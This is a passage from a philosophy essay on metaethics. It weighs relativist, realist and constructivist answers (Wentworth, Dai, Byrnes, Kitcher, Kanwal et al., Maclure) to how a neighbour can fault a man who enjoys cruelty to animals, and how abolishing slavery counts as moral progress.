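In *How Relativism Got Meta*, Sepielli objects that it is very strange for the wrongness of one person's assault on another to depend on what someone in a different time and place thinks. A relativist can reply that the observer's standard need not mention the observer. The neighbour condemns the man's act because of the animal's pain, and would do so whether or not she was there to see it. This makes her judgement less self-centred, but Sepielli objects to the further claim that the pain counts against the act only relative to a standpoint.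 Anyone who finds that claim incredible has a reason to prefer realism. Street's theory may seem stranger still, since on it the attacker's own values determine whether he has a reason not to attack.

Relativism does not require tolerance, though people often assume it does. "Never interfere with people whose standards differ from yours" is itself a standard, and a relativist has no ground for imposing it on everyone. If the neighbour's values require her to protect animals from people who disagree with her, relativism does not forbid it. *How to be a relativist* distinguishes tolerant from intolerant relativism to answer the charge that relativism defeats itself.

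### Wentworth, Dai and the animal torturer

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth distinguished a person's values from what he calls "Goodness", the messages people spread about what others should value. He proposed that people find their values by noticing what they yearn for when they imagine it. Some of the messages in "Goodness", such as the rule against stealing, help nearly everyone. Wentworth suspects that other messages spread because they make children easier to manage or serve someone's politics.

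Wentworth advised readers to work out which parts of Goodness they need, drop the rest, and attend to their own and other people's actual values. His character Albert drops everything at once and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. Wentworth repeated the warning in a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*. To defect here means to take advantage of people who cooperate.

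Byrnes objected that social messages often become values. A twelve-year-old girl may sincerely love a style of dress because she picked it up from older girls she admires. Wentworth agreed that once a message produces yearning by itself, it has become one of the person's values. Another reader said he valued helping sick friends but found the thought of delivering their groceries merely annoying. A third pointed out that a heroin addict yearns for heroin above all else. These cases suggest that yearning is a poor test of what someone cares about for its own sake.

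Wei Dai, who often writes about metaethics in the same online community, raised a more basic problem. He imagined a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose parents and society taught him that it is wrong. Dai said that on Wentworth's account, the sadist should follow Goodness only as far as this helps him torture more animals in the long run.

Wentworth first replied that the sadist may have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends who hate cruelty. But he then accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they "should-according-to-their-own-values" torture lots of them. He thought this was controversial mostly because people want their own values to be the one true universal good.

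With those hyphens, the claim is hard to deny, because it concerns how acts rank by the holder's standard. Even a realist can agree that torture would serve the values of people who loved it. But the realist objects that those people would also have a reason not to torture, which their values don't reflect. Wentworth's remark about motives doesn't answer that objection. He can make his concession and still rank those people's values below his own by the speaker's standard. Yudkowsky and Blackburn would both call the torture wrong, even in that world.

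In the same discussion, Wentworth said that if someone really did want to harm others, he would wish them luck in fulfilling their values and also try to stop them. A critic found this incoherent and preferred that such people never discover what they want. Wentworth answered that misleading people about their own values is deeply wrong by *his* values, and usually backfires. Another reader wanted animal torturers to have simulated animals and the law to keep them away from real ones.

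Another critic doubts that people's feelings are as kind as Wentworth assumes. Most societies have thought wars of conquest glorious, and slavery and serfdom were common. The critic thinks generations of moral teaching produced much of the empathy people now feel, and that this empathy might not survive if the teaching stopped. If so, someone who values compassion has a reason to preserve parts of Goodness even when she doesn't need them herself.

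Dai, who did not offer a rival theory, thinks his feelings and his society's teachings are both possible sources of his real values, and that he would need much more philosophy to know which to keep. In the meantime he wants to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be an atrocity. This is sensible for someone unsure of his values, but it doesn't help with the cruel man, who has finished reflecting and is sure of his.

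### Rival flags

The blogger nostalgebraist makes the charge against such views in an essay about how people should feel if AI systems came to rule a future without humans. He compares people who fear that future, and who hold that values have no independent standing, to a soldier who admits that he would be waving a different flag if he had been born elsewhere. The soldier goes to war for his own flag anyway. He thinks no argument favours his side, so he can only shoot at the enemy, not argue with them, and he wishes he could give up the cause he is dying for.

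Byrnes accepted nearly all of this in *Response to nostalgebraist* (2024). He wrote that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value suffering, but he wasn't, so he values its absence. He doesn't want to kill sadists, but he doesn't want them to succeed either. He rejected only the soldier's wish to be free of his cause, since he saw no reason anyone would want to give up the things they care about most.

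One could argue that such a commitment is arbitrary because accidents of birth explain it and the other side can say exactly the same. In other matters, this kind of discovery should make people less confident. If a woman learned that she believed a claim about the causes of a war only because of the school she attended, she should become less sure of it. The neighbour likewise knows that with different genes and a different upbringing she might have enjoyed what the man enjoys.

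But the school matters because the woman's belief is supposed to match an event that happened regardless of what her teachers said. If non-realists are right, the neighbour's compassion isn't supposed to match an independent fact, so its history doesn't show that it fails to match one. A mother may know that she would have loved a different baby if the hospital had sent her home with one, but that gives her no reason to love her own child less. This defence would also cover the soldier's patriotism and the man's cruelty, so it shows only that a person can keep a commitment after learning where it came from.

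The comparison with flags is also unfair in one respect. Each soldier fights because the country is *his*, and his enemy can give the same reason. The neighbour opposes cruelty because of what it does to the animal, not because the value is hers. She can point to that harm, and many people come to care about it once they see it. The man can't answer that the animal enjoys the cruelty too, only that its pain doesn't count against what he does. But her preference for reasons of this kind is itself a value, and he may not share it.

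She has reasons for her commitment, and it fits with much else she cares about, so it isn't arbitrary in the way a coin toss is. But those reasons need not persuade someone who shares none of her values, and in that sense it is still arbitrary. If moral realism were true, she could add that the man is mistaken, which matters to many people, but he could ignore that too.

People may run out of arguments about what is good, as Nostalgebraist says, but they still have options other than violence. Byrnes points out that companies that don't care about one another still cooperate through contracts, audits and reputations. The neighbours could offer the man something he wants in return for leaving animals alone, or threaten him with prison. Byrnes also recalls reading that attempts to teach sociopaths kindness only made them better at manipulating people, while appealing to their interest in staying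 out of prison had some success. He was not certain of his source, and most cruel people are not sociopaths.

The neighbour also can't tell from the outside whether the man's values are perfectly coherent or he has never thought hard about what he does. If she wrongly decides he is beyond argument, she may use force where a conversation would have worked. Her own values therefore give her a reason to keep talking to him, even after she has taken his animals away.

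## Ranking values by how well they solve moral problems

We can compare the moral codes of whole communities as well as the values of individuals. On a functional approach, a moral code is a tool, and one code is better than another if it does its job better. A sharp knife is better than a blunt one because people use knives to cut, and this doesn't require an independent fact about the value of sharpness. If morality has a job too, a non-realist could rank codes in the same way.

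The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this approach in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021). He calls his view pragmatic naturalism. It explains morality without divine revelation or a special moral sense, and it follows John Dewey in treating moral progress as problem-solving.

### The problem morality first addressed

*Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) begins with chimpanzees and bonobos, because Kitcher thinks our ancestors once lived as they do, in small groups mixed by age and sex. Living this way requires what he calls psychological altruism, in which an animal adjusts its own wishes to fit what it sees another wants, without expecting anything in return. But apes do this only for some companions and only some of the time. A chimpanzee may ignore a companion's wishes if food is tempting enough, which Kitcher calls an altruism failure. Such failures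 lead to conflict, and the long bouts of grooming needed to restore peace limit how large a group can grow.

Kitcher estimates that humans began to give themselves orders at least fifty thousand years ago. Someone about to grab another person's food might think "Don't do that!" because she feared how the others would react. Groups discussed which acts caused trouble and agreed on rules, the first of which were probably to share food and not to start fights. Later they reinforced the rules with other motives, such as pride, solidarity and fear of unseen spirits. Kitcher presents parts of this history only as possibilities. His main claim is that morality began as a "social technology" for remedying altruism failures.

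### Progress without a fixed goal

A technology can improve without approaching an ideal. Cars took people to new places faster, but they also created a need for better roads, traffic signals and driving tests. We can call modern transport better than that of 1800 without knowing what perfect transport would be. Kitcher thinks moral progress is also progress from a problem rather than to a goal. One of his examples is an ancient rule under which a man who killed someone else's child had to lose his own. Punishing the killer himself was an improvement, even if later generations find something better.

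Morality also acquired new functions. Once people had agreed to share, they wanted more to share, so they divided up the work. Eventually they wanted to develop their talents as well as to be safe and fed. A code that lets talented people flourish may do less to secure equal shares for everyone, just as faster transport may be less safe. In these cases the functions do not produce a ranking by themselves, and Kitcher says people have to discuss which combination of gains and losses to accept. He rejects both the rule that a change is progress only if it serves no function less well and the rule that it is progress if it serves any function better.

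Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress. Roughly, "Slavery is wrong" is true if a ban on slavery enters a moral code through a progressive change and would remain in it through any number of further progressive changes. Some moral questions may have no true answer, because two traditions could both keep improving forever without agreeing. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that moral progress is likely to last as long as Kitcher's account requires.

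### An inclusive conversation

*Moral Progress* proposes a method for making progress faster and more reliable, which Kitcher calls democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles. The main steps are these:

1. A situation is provisionally a problem if some person or group resents the fact that the accepted code permits it.
2. Well-informed representatives of the different views in the community decide how urgent the complaint is, starting from sympathy with the people who made it.
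3. If it is urgent, the community holds a conversation that represents everyone affected. Proposals have to fit the best available information, and participants have to engage with one another.
4. A solution is justified if an ideal conversation of this kind would endorse the change. The change is progressive if it would survive an endless series of justified solutions.

In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) uses "problem of exclusion" for cases where people complain and nobody listens, and "false consciousness" for cases where they don't complain because they have absorbed their society's view of them. A girl who has learned that women are unsuited to medicine may not resent being unable to study it. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review from time to time which ambitions they consider suitable for whom, even if nobody has complained.

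### The abolition of slavery

Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an early Quaker opponent of slavery in colonial America. Woolman's employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so, but his journal records that he felt "afflicted in his mind". He did not conclude at once that slavery was wrong. Over the following months he thought about it, discussed his doubts with other Quakers, and argued with defenders of slavery about what Christian duty required. He then spent most of his adult life campaigning for abolition.

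A realist can say that Woolman discovered a truth. This is the simplest explanation of how slavery could be wrong when most free people accepted it, and why it would still have been wrong if the abolitionists had lost. Kitcher replies that Woolman's change of mind doesn't look like a discovery. His argument is like Harman's contrast between the proton and the burning cat. Röntgen discovered X-rays because they made a screen glow, but nobody has explained how the wrongness of slavery affected Woolman and not the thousands of others who did similar things every day. Woolman also couldn't tell from his uneasiness whether it was a moral insight or a personal quirk, so he had to talk it over.

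Realists do not have to claim that Woolman perceived wrongness directly. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts much of Kitcher's account but thinks moral realism is needed to explain why the pragmatic method succeeds. On his view, emotions help give people access to moral facts. Kitcher replies that this does not explain which emotions do so.

A quasi-realist would say that people's attitudes improved by our standards, and she can also say that slavery was always wrong. Because she treats moral judgements as attitudes, her account best explains why Woolman's new judgement changed what he did. Kitcher complains that expressivists have not explained what makes later emotions better than earlier ones. Gamester's ranking of outlooks offers an explanation, which is that the abolitionists' outlook was better informed and more sensitive. But a slaveholder who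 despised sensitivity would have called the same change a decline.

On Kitcher's account, abolition solved a problem. Slaveholders ignored what enslaved people wanted, and the accepted code kept enslaved people out of the conversation in which they could have objected. Woolman reopened that conversation. The account explains why the change took years of argument, and it suggests looking for the next such change among people whose complaints nobody hears. It is less clear how Kitcher can say that slavery was wrong before anyone proposed a ban, because he holds that moral claims *become* true through progress. He can still say that slavery was already a problem, since enslaved people wanted their freedom whatever their masters thought.

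A commentator whom Kellogg quotes objects that much moral progress came from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war. Kitcher hopes that his method will make future progress "less bloody", which implies that past progress did not follow that method. His ideal conversation therefore works better for judging moral changes than for explaining them. People may use force to win a change that participants in an inclusive conversation would have endorsed.

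### Cooperation among masters

Suppose a hundred masters own a thousand slaves. The masters share food, keep their promises to one another and settle disputes peacefully, and they employ enough guards to prevent a revolt. Their moral code does well if the function of morality is to keep the peace, but it fails the slaves if the function is to make people respond to one another's wishes. Whether abolition would be progress depends on which function we choose, and that choice is itself a value judgement.

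Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses Kitcher of switching between two functions, remedying altruism failures and avoiding the social harm they cause. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, answers that conflict is only a symptom of people's limited responsiveness to one another, which is so widespread that communities have to treat it at its source. He argues that in the earliest human groups everyone needed everyone else, so no solution could leave anyone out. He regards the hierarchies that came later as a distortion of the original project.

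This may explain why the first codes treated members as equals, if they did (Buchanan doubts it). But masters with enough guards don't need their slaves' goodwill, so the practical reason for including everyone no longer applies to them. Calling the masters' code a distortion assumes that morality ought to keep serving its original function. We don't assume this about other things people have made. For example, a castle that is now a museum isn't a worse museum because it could no longer withstand a siege.

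Another critic suggested that the word "function" already conceals a value judgement. Kitcher replies that constant social tension would frustrate almost anyone, whatever that person wanted. We can learn this by ordinary observation, just as we can learn that humans normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes, although some people don't. He is right that observation can show whose wishes a code frustrates, but it can't show that the slaves' frustration matters as much as the masters' comfort. Kitcher's method builds in that equality by requiring that the conversation represent everyone affected. Without this requirement, the masters could talk among themselves and agree to continue slavery.

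Kitcher partly concedes this, saying that his theory of progress is incomplete without a view of which functions matter most, and that a philosopher can only propose such a view. He would remind someone who rejects morality altogether how tense life was without it and ask what they would put in its place. The masters can easily answer him, because they want to keep morality for themselves.

What "better" means therefore depends on which function we judge values by. Nearly everyone needs some cooperation, so keeping the peace among people who need one another comes close to a shared standard, but the slave masters' code meets it. Slavery does fail if we judge values by how well they respond to everyone's wishes, a standard the masters don't accept. People who already think that everyone counts can use that standard to rank abolition above slavery and to find where their own code fails.

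The cruel man is in much the same position as the masters. He relies on his neighbours for food and safety, so he has good reason to want a code that protects people, but he can say that such a code does its job without protecting animals. Kitcher introduces altruism as an animal's response to another member of its own species, so hurting a cat was probably not one of the failures that morality first addressed. A cat can't resent what the code permits, though the neighbours can, and somebody could speak for the cat. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher wants conversations about climate change to represent future generations, who can't speak for themselves either. But the man and his neighbours disagree about whether the cat should have a representative.

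### Moral breadth and moral depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a mathematical definition of moral progress for people and machines with limited time and computing power. They represent the beings that matter as points in a network, with links between those that affect one another. A function U scores each state of the network. The true value of a course of action a is the total of all future scores, discounted by γ as in reinforcement learning:

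M*(a) = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states that follow from a. Nobody can calculate this sum for the whole world, so an agent has to simplify in two ways. It can put several beings in one group and treat them all alike. Its *moral breadth*, b, is the number of groups it distinguishes plus the number of links it considers. It can also stop after a certain number of steps into the future, H, which is its *moral depth*. Both use up a limited budget B:

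c₁b + c₂bHᵖ ≤ B

The constants c₁ and c₂ are the costs of representing the network and of looking ahead, and p is at least 1. With a fixed budget, an agent that distinguishes more beings can't see as far ahead. *Moral regret* is the value it loses by simplifying:

Regret = M*(best action) − M*(chosen action)

One strategy shows *moral progress* over another if, given the same budget, it has lower average regret across the situations it is likely to face.

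Kanwal and colleagues give the example of an online platform with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The platform can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the connector's links. Sanctioning all three scores better than sanctioning only the extremists over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297), but worse in the long run (−0.955 against −0.634).

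Now suppose that c₁ is 10, c₂ and p are 1, and the budget is 140. The agent can divide up the five accounts in three ways, and we count links within a group as well as between groups:

| What the agent distinguishes | Breadth | Depth it can afford | Whom it sanctions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five accounts | 11 | 2 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 7 | 10 | Extremists only | 0 |
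| Extremists with connector, moderates | 5 | 18 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |

An agent that distinguishes all five accounts can't look far enough ahead to foresee the resentment. An agent that groups the connector with the extremists can foresee it, but can't sanction the two separately. Moving to the middle row is progress, although the agent's values stay the same. The example also shows that people with the same values can disagree because one considers more beings and another thinks further ahead.

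The framework takes as given which beings are in the network and how U scores their lives. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values. The masters' code may have no regret if the network contains only the masters, but it has a great deal if the network also contains the slaves and U counts their suffering. That difference comes only from what we put into the network and U.

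The formal definition of breadth doesn't capture moral exclusion either. Kanwal and colleagues describe breadth as the range of beings an agent treats as morally relevant. In their equations, however, every being in the network belongs to some group, and the agent always scores its welfare correctly. An agent with little breadth treats different beings alike, but it doesn't ignore any of them. The model therefore cannot represent a slaveholder who understands what he is doing and doesn't care. Nor can it represent the cruel man, who may know each of his animals well and think far ahead, but whose neighbours object to how he scores the animals' pain.

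### Coherence within a shared morality

Maclure's (2020) contextual constructivism, set out in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, starts from Street's theory but tests values against the morality a community has inherited instead of one person's attitudes. This morality consists of shared principles, laws and firm judgements. Maclure applies the test to assisted dying. Many societies already let competent patients refuse life-saving treatment and let doctors sedate dying patients until they die. He argues that a society that accepts these practices and values personal autonomy is inconsistent if it refuses to help competent, incurably ill people to die.

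Maclure also explains how a shared morality changes, and gives struggle a larger role than Kitcher does. Canada once took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools that forbade them to speak their own languages. Few people defend this now. Maclure thinks Indigenous peoples' resistance changed Canadians' minds, rather than Canadians spontaneously seeing a moral truth. He also cites Michele Moody-Adams, who argued that slavery persisted because people were culpably willing to ignore suffering, not because they failed to perceive a property of wrongness.

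Critics of slavery could appeal to principles its defenders shared, as Woolman did with Christian duty. Maclure admits that his theory gives no grounds for criticising a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas, but he points out that real societies contain people who disagree. Every slave society contained such people, if we count the enslaved as members. If the shared morality includes only free citizens' judgements, it might coherently endorse slavery.

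The cruel man lives in a society that condemns cruelty to animals, so his conduct is wrong by its shared morality. Maclure goes further than Street in thinking that such rules give people some reason to comply even if they reject them. The man can agree that the rule exists, and that he may lose his animals if he breaks it, but deny that it gives him any other reason to stop. Maclure's test is a bigger problem for the neighbour who buys factory-farmed meat, since a town that bans cruelty but tolerates such farms is hard to call consistent. The town could remove the inconsistency by reforming the farms, but also by dropping the ban.
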